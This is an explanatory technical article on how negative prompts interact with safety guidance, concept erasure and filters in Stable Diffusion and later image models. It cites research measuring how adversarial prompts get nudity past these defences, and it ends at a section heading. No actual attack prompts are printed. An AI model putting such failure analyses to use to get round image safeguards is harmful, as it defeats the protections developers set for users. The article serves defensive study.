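# Why negative prompts and safety measures interact unpredictably in text-to-image diffusion models

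## How a prompt becomes an image, and where safety measures act

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, over tens of steps, until an image is left. Researchers have studied Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, more thoroughly than any other such model because anyone can download its weights (the numbers set during training) and run it at home.

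Most programs for running Stable Diffusion offer a second text box beside the prompt for a negative prompt, which lists things to keep out of the picture, such as "glasses", "blurry" or "extra fingers". Developers also add safety measures, which some users call "alignment filters", to keep out content they don't want, especially nudity and gore. Several of these measures work by changing the same numbers inside the model that a negative prompt changes. This is hidden from users, who can enter a harmless word in either box and get a blurred picture, a different subject or a black square, often with no indication why.

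Following a harmless request through the image generation process shows where negative prompts and safety measures interact. In this example, the prompt is "portrait of a woman" and the negative prompt is "glasses".

### From words to vectors

Stable Diffusion is several networks run in sequence. CompVis, the research group behind the model, published one of the first versions in the repository *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, which has separate folders for a text encoder, a noise predictor, an autoencoder that converts between images and a compressed form, and a safety checker.

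A prompt first goes through the text encoder. Stable Diffusion's comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained for a different purpose. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. At each training step, the encoders turn every image and text in a batch of 32,768 pairs into a vector, a long list of numbers. Matching every image with every text gives more than a billion possible pairs, of which 32,768 are correct. Training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors point in similar directions for the correct pairs but not for the others.

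The team first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow. Matching whole captions to images was much more efficient, so they made that the objective. It trains an encoder to capture what a caption is about much more than it trains it to capture small words. Captions seldom mention what a photograph lacks, so an encoder can match nearly all its pairs correctly while giving "no" and "without" very little weight.

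Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text encoder somewhat differently from how OpenAI trained it. CLIP compares one vector per text, taken from an end marker. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, Stable Diffusion instead passes on the "non-pooled" output, which has a separate vector for every position in the text. Of the 77 positions, "Portrait of a woman" fills four, a start and an end marker take two, and padding fills the rest. The same encoder processes the word "glasses" separately, producing a second block of 77 vectors that is not yet connected to the first.

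### Removing the noise

The picture starts as a grid of random numbers. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed running the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, to save computation. In Stable Diffusion, the latent for a 512 by 512 pixel picture is a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers per cell, which makes 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. An integer called the seed determines the random starting numbers. The same seed, texts and settings give the same picture, apart from small differences between machines.

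At each step, the noise predictor, a type of network called a U-Net, receives the current noisy latent, the step number and a block of text vectors. It outputs a noise prediction, which is an estimate of the noise in the latent. A separate routine, the sampler, uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner latent for the next step. After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

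The text enters the U-Net through layers of cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues define as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q comes from the image and has one row for each location. K and V come from the text and have one row for each of the 77 positions. The constant d is the length of the vectors that the layer compares. For each location, the layer scores how well its row of Q matches each row of K. The softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the rows of V. In the example, "woman" might have a large weight in a patch where a face is forming, while "portrait" has more weight in a patch near the edge. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes this as a soft alignment between parts of the text and regions of the image.

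Because the weights are never negative, the averaging can make a word count for more or less at a given location but cannot subtract it, so any subtraction has to happen elsewhere.

### The formula, and one substitution

Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced classifier-free guidance in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* to trade some variety for higher image quality. They randomly removed the description of the image during training, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without it. Their descriptions were class labels, such as a breed of dog. CompVis did the same with text for later versions of Stable Diffusion, dropping it 10 per cent of the time.

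When the model generates an image, the network therefore makes two noise predictions at every step. Write ε(prompt) for the one with the prompt and ε(empty) for the one with an empty text, the unconditional prediction. The sampler receives a mixture of them:

guided prediction = ε(empty) + s · [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]

Ho and Salimans write it as (1 + w) · ε(prompt) − w · ε(empty), which is the same formula with the guidance scale s equal to 1 + w. At a scale of 0 the prompt has no effect, and at 1 the formula gives the plain prediction for the prompt. Above 1, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the model also moves away from the unguided prediction. People nearly always set the scale well above 1. Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* uses 7.5, which gives the prediction for the prompt a weight of 7.5 and the one for the empty text a weight of minus 6.5.

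A negative prompt takes the place of the empty text:

guided prediction = ε(negative) + s · [ε(prompt) − ε(negative)]

*Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule in this form, and *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives it in the other notation. Negative prompting required no retraining. *否定提示* ("negative prompt"), a machine-translated page of documentation for a web interface to Stable Diffusion, shows that the code now encodes the user's text where it used to encode an empty string. The developer who wrote the page believed he was the first to do this, though the only evidence is his own word. He also correctly noted that the change needs no extra computation, because the program was already making two predictions per step.

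When the guidance scale s is 1, the negative prompt cancels out. Above 1, it replaces the empty text, so guidance pushes away from the negative prompt instead of from "any image at all." For a given noisy latent, this changes the guided prediction by exactly (s − 1) · [ε(empty) − ε(negative)].

Invented figures can illustrate this amplification. Suppose that for one number in the latent the network predicts 0.10 with the empty text and 0.20 with "portrait of a woman". At a scale of 7.5, the guided value is 0.85. If the prediction for "glasses" is 0.16, putting the word in the negative box lowers the guided value to 0.46. If that prediction is 0.24 instead, the guided value is −0.06 and the push has changed direction. The two predictions for "glasses" differ by only 0.08, but the guided values that the sampler receives differ by 0.52. This happens for thousands of numbers at every step.

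The network predicts noise for the text "glasses" from the current latent, whether or not the woman is wearing any, and the sampler steers away from that prediction. Ban and colleagues point out that the positive and negative prompts attend to the same noisy latent independently and interact only indirectly, after the subtraction in the formula.

### "Without glasses" is something else

A negative prompt is different from negated wording, though new readers often confuse the two. Negated wording puts "no", "without" or "un-" in the ordinary prompt, as in "portrait of a woman without glasses". The whole phrase goes through the text encoder and contributes to ε(prompt), the part of the formula that the model moves towards, so none of it is subtracted. The glasses can disappear only if the encoder turns "without glasses" into vectors that the U-Net treats differently from those for "glasses",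 and CLIP's training did little to encourage this distinction.

In Stable Diffusion Art's tutorial *How does negative prompt work?*, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced more prominent mustaches from the prompt "Portrait photo of a man without mustache" than from the plain prompt "Portrait photo of a man". Adding "mustache" as a negative prompt to the plain prompt removed the mustaches. The tutorial attributes the first result to cross-attention not linking "without" to "mustache", but this is a guess. The pictures illustrate well the difference between excluding something in the prompt and using a negative prompt, but there are only a handful of them and no count, so they don't show how often either method fails.

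### Five places to intervene

Safety measures can act at five points on the path that the portrait has just taken:

1. Training data: developers remove harmful images before training, so that the model never learns to draw them.
2. Weights: concept erasure alters the trained network so that it no longer renders a chosen concept.
3. Guidance: safety guidance leaves the weights alone and, during generation, steers the noise prediction away from a developer's list of harmful concepts.
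4. Prompt filter: a separate check reads the text of the request and rejects it before any picture exists.
5. Output checker: another check inspects the finished image and withholds it if it looks unsafe.

The first is in principle the most thorough, but it is the hardest to apply once a model has been trained. Jain and colleagues call retraining on cleaned data often impractical because of the size of the datasets and the cost, which is why so much research goes into the second and third. The Stable Diffusion v1 models were trained on data that includes adult material, according to their model card, which describes the model as "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". CompVis released an output checker with the weights, but *稳定扩散模型(Stable diffusion model)*, a Chinese-language explanation of the code, lists it as an optional component. Users can leave it out when they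 run the model on a home computer, while a company that hosts the model decides which measures to use and may run several at once.

Safety measures interact with the negative prompt in different ways. Safety guidance modifies the same sum of noise predictions that the negative prompt contributes to. Concept erasure and data filtering change the network that computes every term in that sum, so they can alter its prediction for "glasses" even if glasses were not the target. A prompt filter doesn't change the noise predictions, but it may check the negative prompt as well as the main one, in which case a user who enters "nudity" there to avoid it could trigger the filter. An output checker examines only the finished image, but the negative prompt can still affect the checker's result by changing that image.

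### How a model refuses without words

A diffusion model cannot tell the user that it has declined a request, as a chatbot can. Its decoder turns whatever latent it receives into a grid of coloured pixels, and no part of the network produces text for the user, although the model can draw lettering as part of the picture. Any explanation the user gets comes from other software, such as the website, the filter, or a language model that sits in front of the image generator. Without one, the user can see a safety measure only through its effect on the image. The list below gives the usual effects, each with a cause unrelated to safety that can look the same.

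| What the user gets | Where it usually comes from | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Error message, no image | Prompt filter | A fault on the server |
| Black image | Output checker | Numerical overflow in the decoder |
| Blurred image | Output checker on some hosted services | Too few steps, or a style word in the prompt |
| Substituted content, such as clothes or a different object | Safety guidance or concept erasure | The model following the prompt poorly |
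| Malformed bodies | Data filtering or concept erasure | The model's ordinary trouble with people |
| Bland, generic scene | Safety guidance or concept erasure | A vague prompt or a low guidance scale |

A user who gets an error message knows that something stopped the request, but a black image is more ambiguous. The standard software library for Stable Diffusion writes a warning to the programmer's log when its checker blacks out a picture, but someone using a website built on that library may never see the warning. In the cases further down the table, the user gets only a picture. A refusal-like distortion is an image that comes out blurred, altered, malformed or generic because a safety measure acted, with no message explaining this.

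Ordinary model errors make it hard to tell whether a safety measure has distorted an image. The Stable Diffusion model card warns that faces and people in general may not be generated properly, and that the model struggles to combine objects as instructed, giving "A red cube on top of a blue sphere" as an example. So a twisted hand in a portrait doesn't show that a safety measure interfered. Showing that requires running the same prompt with the same seed and settings, once with the measure on and once with it off. Researchers can do this with open weights, but customers of a closed service can't.

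### What has changed in newer models

Later systems follow much the same steps with some new parts. Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, replaces the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, in which text and image exchange information in both directions. It also adds T5, a text encoder that Google trained on text alone, alongside two CLIP encoders. DeepFloyd IF had already used T5 in place of CLIP. *Imagen*, another set of Chinese-language programming notes, points out this difference from Stable Diffusion. Some later models, such as Qwen-Image, encode the prompt with a full language model. Such encoders were trained on far more sentences in which "not" matters, so they may handle negated wording better.

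Negative prompts no longer work in every model. Some fast models have been trained to produce an image in a few steps, with only one prediction per step. Without a second prediction, a negative prompt has nothing to replace, so it may have no effect even if the interface still has a box for it. Results from Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore apply to a newer model only if that model still computes the same subtraction.

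### What "unpredictably" would mean

With a fixed seed, the pipeline is deterministic, but its output may still be unpredictable in one of two senses. In the stronger sense, no one could tell in advance what the image will look like, even knowing the prompt, the negative prompt and the active safety measures. That would be a problem for research. In the weaker sense, the outcome follows fairly regular rules that researchers can state and test, and seems unpredictable only because the user cannot see which measures are running. A short on-screen notice would help a lot in that case.

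The evidence comes from several kinds of work and varies in strength. Theory can predict what the subtraction should do, but its assumptions hold only roughly in real networks. Experiments inside the network track noise predictions and attention weights step by step, usually for a few prompts and one or two models. Benchmarks measure how often naming an unwanted thing removes it, but not why it fails. Experiments that run a negative prompt and a safety measure together test the interaction directly. Studies of side effects measure which harmless words work less well after a developer erases a harmful concept, and audits of filters measure which harmless requests get blocked. Observations of released models are the closest to what users encounter but the hardest to interpret, because the company rarely says which measures were on.

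## What theory predicts when a negative prompt is subtracted

Negative prompting began as a small change to the code, and the theory came later. The theory treats the subtraction as specifying how much more or less likely the guided model should be to produce each image. It predicts that a negative prompt can go wrong in several ways, including weakening the rest of the picture and steering the model towards the thing the prompt names.

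### A ratio of densities

Write x for the noisy latent and p(x | text) for its probability density given a text. The density is high for latents that fit the text and low for others. A diffusion model doesn't compute this density, but its noise prediction gives the density's slope. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, give the relation as

slope of log p(x | text) = −ε(text) / √(1 − ᾱ)

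where ᾱ is a number between 0 and 1 that the noise schedule fixes for each step. Removing the predicted noise therefore moves the latent uphill, towards images that are more probable under the text.

Adding and subtracting slopes of logarithms amounts to multiplying and dividing the densities themselves. The negative-prompt formula is the same as s · ε(prompt) − (s − 1) · ε(negative), so the sampler climbs the slope of

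p(x | prompt)^s / p(x | negative)^(s − 1)

In theory, subtracting a negative prompt at a guidance scale of 7.5 raises an image's probability density under the prompt to the power 7.5 and divides it by the density under the negative prompt to the power 6.5. The result is high for images that fit the prompt well and the negative prompt badly, which is what the user wants. But adding noise to a ratio of two densities doesn't give the ratio of the two noisy densities, so even with perfect noise predictions, the sampler would not draw images from exactly this distribution.

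The ratio does not separate the glasses from the rest of a typical picture of glasses. Photographs captioned "glasses" often show a face, and so do portraits. Suppose that a close-up of a woman's face without glasses has four times the density under "portrait of a woman" that it has with no text. Plain guidance multiplies the no-text density by 4^7.5, or 32,768. If the density under "glasses" is also four times as high, because the image shows a face, the negative prompt cuts that factor to 4. If it is eight times as high, the factor drops to about 0.04. The guided model then gives this image less weight than it would with no text, although the image is a good answer to the request. These figures are invented, but it follows from the formula that the negative prompt penalises whatever the two texts have in common.

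The ratio can also grow without limit as the density under the negative prompt approaches zero, so an image can get a high value by being very unlike the negative prompt even if it fits the prompt only loosely. Koulischer and colleagues analyse the simpler case of a negative prompt without a positive one, where the target is p(x) / p(negative | x)^λ. Here p(negative | x) is the probability that x fits the negative prompt, and λ sets the strength of the push away from it. They point out that this expression may have an infinite total over all images. If it does, it doesn't define a probability distribution, and the sampler has no proper target.

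Suppose that images vary along a single line and that the prompt and negative prompt each give a bell curve of the same width. At a scale of 7.5, the ratio is another bell curve of that width, with its centre 7.5 times as far from the negative prompt's centre as the prompt's centre is. If the negative prompt's curve is narrower than the prompt's, the ratio's centre moves further out. Once the negative prompt's variance falls below about 87 per cent of the prompt's, the ratio grows without limit in both directions. The ordinary pairing of a broad prompt with a specific negative prompt would fit that description.

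### Portrait and glasses on two axes

The same effects show up in the noise predictions. Imagine that a prediction has only two components, one for how strongly it moves the latent towards a portrait and one for how strongly it moves it towards glasses. For a given latent at a given step, the network might produce these values:

| Text | Portrait | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| "Portrait of a woman" | 1 | 0.2 |
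| "Glasses" | 0.4 | 1 |

The prompt has a small glasses component because some women in portraits wear glasses, and the negative prompt has a portrait component because pictures of glasses often include a face.

Plain guidance at 7.5 gives 7.5 × (1, 0.2) = (7.5, 1.5), a strong push towards a portrait with a slight lean towards glasses. With "glasses" as the negative prompt, the calculation is

(0.4, 1) + 7.5 × [(1, 0.2) − (0.4, 1)] = (0.4, 1) + (4.5, −6.0) = (4.9, −5.0)

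The portrait component has lost about a third of its strength, although the user didn't ask to weaken it. In 2023, Armandpour and colleagues proposed one remedy, which is to subtract only the part of the negative direction that is perpendicular to the prompt's direction.

The glasses component has gone from 1.5 to −5.0. A portrait can't have fewer than zero glasses, so the push beyond zero has to change something else in the image, perhaps the eyes or the pose. A weight of 1.5 on the negative prompt would have brought the glasses component to exactly zero and left the portrait component at 6.9. The formula applies a weight of 6.5 instead because a single setting, the guidance scale, controls both how closely the image follows the prompt and how strongly it avoids the negative prompt. A user who raises the scale to get a better portrait also pushes the image harder away from glasses.

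### When the two predictions coincide

The push can also be too weak. Jain and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Call the distance between the two noise predictions the gap, δ = ‖ε(prompt) − ε(negative)‖. Subtracting ε(negative) from both sides of the negative-prompt formula leaves

guided prediction − ε(negative) = s · [ε(prompt) − ε(negative)]

and taking lengths on both sides gives

distance of the guided prediction from ε(negative) = s · δ

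In the two-axis example the gap is exactly 1, so the guided prediction is 7.5 away from the prediction for "glasses". Suppose that at another latent the prompt's prediction is (0.46, 0.92), which leaves a gap of only 0.1. The guided prediction is then (0.85, 0.4), which moves the latent towards glasses. If the two predictions coincide, the gap is zero and the guided prediction is (0.4, 1), the prediction for "glasses" itself, so the negative prompt guides the image towards what it was meant to exclude. Jain and colleagues call this guidance collapse.

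Even in a complete collapse, the negative prompt reduces the unwanted content but doesn't push it away. Without a negative prompt, plain guidance would have amplified the same prediction to (3.0, 7.5). The negative prompt removes that amplification, so the model draws glasses as it would at a guidance scale of 1.

Collapse depends on the predictions, not the wording, so two texts with no words in common can cause it. Jain and colleagues measured the gap in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for harmless prompts and for adversarial prompts, which bring out a suppressed concept without naming it. The gap was smaller for the adversarial prompts throughout the run. It was below 1.0 with a probability of 0.39 for adversarial prompts and 0.10 for harmless ones. A noise prediction with 16,384 components of ordinary size has a length of about 128, so two predictions with a gap of 1.0 are nearly identical. Most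 measurements were above 1.0 even for adversarial prompts. Collapse is therefore a matter of degree, and harmless prompts sometimes come close to it too.

Jain and colleagues change what happens in that situation by starting the push from the unconditional prediction:

guided prediction = ε(empty) + s · [ε(prompt) − ε(negative)]

This is the basis of their method, TraSCE. When the gap is zero, the result is ε(empty) instead of ε(negative), so the model continues as if it had no text. That is safer, but it also drops everything else the user asked for, so the picture will probably be bland or generic. They acknowledge that TraSCE can produce less specific and less coherent images for garbled adversarial prompts, where it isn't clear what the picture should show. The new anchor also doesn't fix the overshoot. In the portrait example it gives (4.5, −6.0), slightly further past zero than before.

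TraSCE then causes the collapse deliberately. Before each denoising step, it adjusts the latent to shrink the gap δ, with a strength that contains the factor exp(−δ² / 2σ²). The constant σ sets how small the gap must be before the adjustment matters. With σ at 1, TraSCE's setting for nudity, the factor is 0.61 at a gap of 1 and 0.01 at a gap of 3. The adjustment therefore pulls the sampler towards the no-text prediction when the network's predictions for the two texts are already close, and has very little effect otherwise.

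They tested the parts separately on 95 adversarial prompts for nudity. With no defence, a detector found nudity in 94 per cent of the images. An ordinary negative prompt reduced this to 35 per cent, the new anchor to 12 per cent, and the anchor and the adjustment together to 2 per cent. The drop from 35 to 12 per cent came from changing one term in the formula, which is good but not conclusive evidence that collapse caused many of the failures, because the new anchor also pushes somewhat differently when nothing has collapsed. The full method also worked on FLUX.1-dev, a newer model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, where nudity detections on a public set of unsafe prompts fell from 605 to 10.

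The measured effect of TraSCE on harmless prompts depends on the metric. Jain and colleagues generated 10,000 images from captions of everyday photographs and computed the FID, a statistical distance between two collections of images for which lower is better. It was 17.4 with TraSCE and 16.7 without, a small difference, but an average over thousands of unrelated captions can hide a large loss for particular words. When they suppressed one of ten object classes and prompted the model for the other nine, the share of images that a classifier recognised correctly fell from 78.2 to 55.8 per cent.

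### Too strong for one image, too weak for another

The formula subtracts the same amount whether or not the unwanted thing is on its way. The two-axis example shows this if the prompt's glasses component varies and everything else stays the same:

| Prompt's lean towards glasses | Plain guidance | With "glasses" as negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (1, 0) | (7.5, 0) | (4.9, −6.5) |
| Slight (1, 0.2) | (7.5, 1.5) | (4.9, −5.0) |
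| Strong (1, 1.2) | (7.5, 9.0) | (4.9, 2.5) |

Each row loses 2.6 from the portrait component and 6.5 from the glasses component. In the top row there were no glasses to remove, so the whole subtraction is a side effect. In the bottom row the subtraction is too weak and the image still moves towards glasses, so no fixed weight suits both rows.

Koulischer and colleagues argue that the problem is worse than a constant push, because the push is weak near unwanted images and strong near those the user would like. In their version of the formula, the push follows the slope of log p(negative | x). That probability is near 1 and almost flat close to an unwanted image, but falls steeply further away. They illustrate this with three points on a plane, one of them unwanted, and warn against reading too much into the example, since the distribution of real photographs is far more complicated and negative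 prompts do work in practice.

Their experiments with Stable Diffusion 2 still suggest that the side effect is real. They wrote five prompts that imply objects without naming them, such as a classic British breakfast, and paired each with a related negative prompt ("Egg, sausage") and an unrelated one ("The view of a skyline"), which should leave the image unchanged. They used CLIP to score how similar each image was to the one generated from the same seed without negative guidance, then subtracted the related prompt's score from the unrelated prompt's score. A clearly positive difference means that the method changes the image mainly when the negative prompt is related to it. Ordinary negative prompting averaged only 0.007, so unrelated negative prompts changed the images nearly as much as related ones did. For one of the five prompts the difference was negative, meaning that the unrelated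 negative prompt changed the image more.

### Weighting the push by the odds

Koulischer and colleagues derive their alternative, Dynamic Negative Guidance, from a different target. Let P be the probability that the picture under way fits the negative prompt. Instead of dividing by a power of P, they multiply the density by 1 − P. That factor is always between 0 and 1, so it can't make the total infinite. By the chain rule, the slope of log(1 − P) is the slope of log P times −P / (1 − P). With a user's prompt in place, the guided prediction becomes

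ε(prompt) − w · [ε(negative) − ε(prompt)], with w = λ₀ · P / (1 − P)

where λ₀ is a constant that sets the overall strength. If w never changed, this would be the ordinary negative-prompt formula with w equal to s − 1. The new ingredient is the odds, P / (1 − P), which are close to zero when the unwanted thing is improbable and grow as it becomes likely.

The network doesn't output P, so the method starts from a low guess, such as 1 per cent, and updates it after each step. It compares the new latent with two forecasts, one from the noise prediction for the negative prompt and one from the prediction it is guiding. P goes up if the latent is closer to the negative prompt's forecast, and down if not. Koulischer and colleagues give the example of a model that can only draw cats removing noise from a picture of a truck. Its forecast will be far off, so P drops quickly.

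They first removed single classes from models that generate small images, either handwritten digits (MNIST) or photographs in ten categories (CIFAR10). For all four classes they tried in each collection, at settings strict enough to eliminate nearly all of the unwanted class, their method produced better images and kept the remaining classes in better balance than a fixed weight did. On the breakfast test and its four companions, it averaged 0.052, against 0.007 for ordinary negative prompting. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the team tuned the settings for each prompt and didn't use a detector to check whether the unwanted objects had gone. They also report that a higher λ₀ doesn't always produce a larger change, because the odds can shrink in response, and that a badly tuned version can give unpredictable results.

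The odds are very sensitive to errors in P when P is close to 1. They are 1 when P is 0.5, 9 when it is 0.9, and 99 when it is 0.99. An error of one percentage point can roughly double the push, since the odds rise from 49 to 99 between 0.98 and 0.99. The method therefore caps P below 1.

In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem with ordinary text prompts. A digit either is a zero or isn't, but "not nudity" doesn't describe any particular kind of picture, and the estimate of P seldom got close to 1. The weight stayed near zero, and raising λ₀ didn't help. Amplifying each update to P made the method act, but harmless images then often came out blurred or oversaturated. Capping the weight reduced this damage but usually let more nudity through. They tested their own reimplementation, which combines the two texts differently from the original,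 and this may explain part of the problem.

### Subtracting down to a threshold

Choi and colleagues replace the odds with a score for how far the unwanted concept is present. At a single step it is, up to a weighting,

‖ε(prompt) − ε(empty)‖² − ‖ε(prompt) − ε(negative)‖²

The score is high when the prompt's prediction is far from the no-text prediction and close to the negative prompt's. It is derived from an estimate of how much more probable the picture is under the negative prompt than with no text, so calculating it doesn't require a definition of "not nudity". In the two-axis example, the score is −0.36 for the prompt with no lean towards glasses, 0.04 for the slight lean and 2.04 for the strong one. The full score is the sum of the values from the steps so far and a look-ahead term based on the network's current estimate of the finished image.

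Concept Removal Guidance does not change the prompt's prediction if the score is below a threshold. If the score is above it, the method makes the smallest change to the prediction that brings the score back to the threshold. Because the condition is linear in the prediction, this change is a projection, which moves the prediction straight to the nearest point on a boundary. With a threshold of zero and only the current step, the boundary in the example is the line halfway between the empty text and "glasses". The strong lean (1, 1.2) moves to about (0.65, 0.32), the slight lean (1, 0.2) hardly moves, and (1, 0) stays where it is. Choi and colleagues multiply the correction by a constant, 1.8 for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, because this suppressed more.

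They compared the methods on several public sets of adversarial prompts for nudity. The table below shows the percentage of images in which a detector found nudity for three of these sets. The last column gives the FID between each method's images and the original model's images for 1,000 harmless captions, so a lower figure means less interference.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diff | FID, harmless captions |
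|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.4 | 65.5 | 94.9 | – |
| Fixed weight | 33.8 | 18.3 | 45.3 | 51.7 |
| TraSCE | 29.1 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 57.1 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 36.1 |

Their method suppressed the most on two of the three sets and changed harmless images the least. On PartiPrompts, a broader collection of 1,632 harmless prompts, its FID was 25.1, against 40.9 for the fixed weight. Much of this advantage comes from the threshold. When they lowered it from 30 to 0, which made the method intervene more often, the FID on harmless captions rose to 52.1, about the same as with a fixed weight.

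Results were worse for harmless requests that resembled the target. Using SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, Choi and colleagues suppressed Brad Pitt and prompted for four other actors. One automated check identified those actors in 76 per cent of the images, down from 93 per cent without the method. Another showed a drop from 100 to only 96 per cent, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

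The rankings come from the teams that built the methods, and figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable. Jain and colleagues report a 2 per cent failure rate for TraSCE on a set of prompts called Ring-A-Bell, while Choi and colleagues measured 17 per cent on their version of the set. The two teams used different detector thresholds and different lists of negative words. The "fixed weight" baseline also differs slightly, because Choi and colleagues subtract the difference between the negative and no-text predictions from the prompt's prediction.

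The sampler and the choice of negative words can matter as much as the choice of method. When Choi and colleagues switched to another sampler, TraSCE's failure rate on P4D halved to 13.9 per cent, while the fixed weight's failure rate on MMA-Diff rose from 45.3 to 59.8 per cent. Their own method failed on 16.4 per cent of MMA-Diff prompts with their own list of negative words, and on 27.1 per cent with words from the chatbot Grok.

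### From a noise prediction to a picture

This algebra covers one step, but most of these experiments ran fifty. After the first step, the runs with and without a negative prompt have different latents and therefore different noise predictions, so nobody can add up the pushes in advance. The same push can also have different effects early and late in the run. Adaptive rules add a feedback loop, because they set the weight based on the current latent, and that weight then affects the next latent.

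A strong push can also move the latent away from anything in the training data. The network was trained on real images with added noise, and the theory's assumption that its predictions are accurate slopes may not hold for such a latent. Another network, the decoder, then turns the latent into a picture, and it has no axis that corresponds to glasses. A push of (4.9, −5.0) could produce a clean portrait, a face with smeared eyes, or a woman looking away from the camera.

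Koulischer and colleagues used a prompt describing a medieval feast with knights and nobles, along with the unrelated negative prompt "Kids playing football". With ordinary negative prompting, all the people disappeared from the hall. They think the word "kids" probably caused this. That fits the theory, since children and knights are both people and the subtraction penalises what the two prompts share. But the formula gives only the direction and size of a push, so only the finished picture showed that the hall would be empty.

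## How safety methods reuse the same subtraction

Several well-known safety measures are in effect negative prompts that a developer wrote in advance. They steer the network away from its own noise prediction for an unwanted text, either during image generation or through extra training beforehand. A user's negative prompt then enters a sum that already contains the developer's subtraction, and we can use the algebra from the last section to predict the outcome.

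*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) groups negative prompts, safety guidance and one common form of concept erasure as negative guidance. In its experiments, all three had trouble reducing nudity past a certain point, and the paper speculates that negative guidance itself is the reason.

### A third noise prediction

The standard example of safety guidance comes from Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They add a third noise prediction to the usual two, for a text that names 20 harmful things, from "hate" and "nudity" to "theft" and "weapons":

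guided prediction = ε(empty) + s · [ε(prompt) − ε(empty) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(harmful) − ε(empty)]

The factor μ has its own value for each of the 16,384 numbers in the latent. It is 0 wherever ε(prompt) − ε(harmful) is at or above a threshold λ. Elsewhere, it is the absolute value of that difference times a constant of at least 200, capped at 1. (The printed formula has "max" where the text describes this cap.) A difference of 0.005 is therefore enough to reach the cap, and μ works almost like an on/off switch.

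Suppose the harmful list contains only "glasses", with the two-axis values from the last section. The difference between the prompt's prediction and the harmful one is (0.6, −0.8). With a threshold of 0.025, μ is 0 for the portrait component and 1 for the glasses component, and the guided prediction is (7.5, −6.0). An ordinary negative prompt gave (4.9, −5.0), so the threshold improves on it by protecting the portrait component.

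No single number in a real latent represents glasses, though, so the selection is much less precise. The rule is also one-sided. If the harmful prediction for a number is −1 and the prompt's is −0.2, the difference is 0.8, so the method doesn't change that number, even though both predictions move it in the same direction.

Two more settings control the timing. During a warm-up of up to 15 steps, the method doesn't apply γ, so that the overall composition can form first. Momentum then adds a fraction m of a running average ν of earlier pushes:

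γ = μ · [ε(harmful) − ε(empty)] + m · ν

new ν = β · ν + (1 − β) · γ

If the push points the same way at every step, with m at 0.5 and β at 0.7, γ grows to about 1.8 times its original size after ten steps and eventually doubles. The average builds up during the warm-up, so the first push the sampler receives can already be large.

Schramowski and colleagues tested their four configurations on 4,703 user-written Stable Diffusion prompts that were likely to produce inappropriate images, generating ten images per prompt. The last column gives the share of images that two automated classifiers flagged.

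| Configuration | Warm-up steps | Constant | Threshold λ | Momentum m | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | – | – | – | – | 39% |
| List as negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 18% |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% |

The paper suggests that most of the images flagged at the Max setting were false alarms. To remove nudity, the Medium setting tended to put the person in something like a bikini, while Strong and Max produced something closer to a dress.

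At Max, the threshold is so high that μ is 1 for nearly every number. Leaving momentum aside, the two occurrences of ε(empty) inside the brackets cancel:

guided prediction = ε(empty) + s · [ε(prompt) − ε(harmful)]

Jain and colleagues used this formula two years later as the basis of TraSCE. Schramowski and colleagues themselves say that Max often changes images much as a negative prompt does.

A list of 20 harms still produces only one noise prediction, though different harms may correspond to different directions. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, ran Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different lists. On sexual prompts, 67.2 per cent of images were harmful with no safety measure, 3.2 per cent with a list covering only sexual content, 48.8 per cent with a list covering every category, and 72.4 per cent with a list covering only "hate". They attribute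 these differences to directions that partly cancel or oppose one another, and their visualisations of the noise predictions support that explanation.

### Removing a direction from the prompt

SAFREE, by Yoon and colleagues, does its subtracting earlier, on the text vectors. As Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the method builds a subspace from the vectors of unsafe words and adjusts any word in the prompt whose vector comes close to it. The adjustment is an orthogonal projection, according to Xiang and colleagues. For a single harmful direction u of length 1, it replaces a word's vector v with

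v − (v · u) u

If u lies along the second axis, a vector of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). The U-Net then receives the altered prompt, and guidance runs as usual. SAFREE doesn't change the unconditional prediction, so a user's negative prompt can still replace it. But if SAFREE has already removed a portrait prompt's lean towards glasses, also subtracting "glasses" has only side effects, as in the last section's example of a prompt with no such lean.

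### Training the subtraction into the weights

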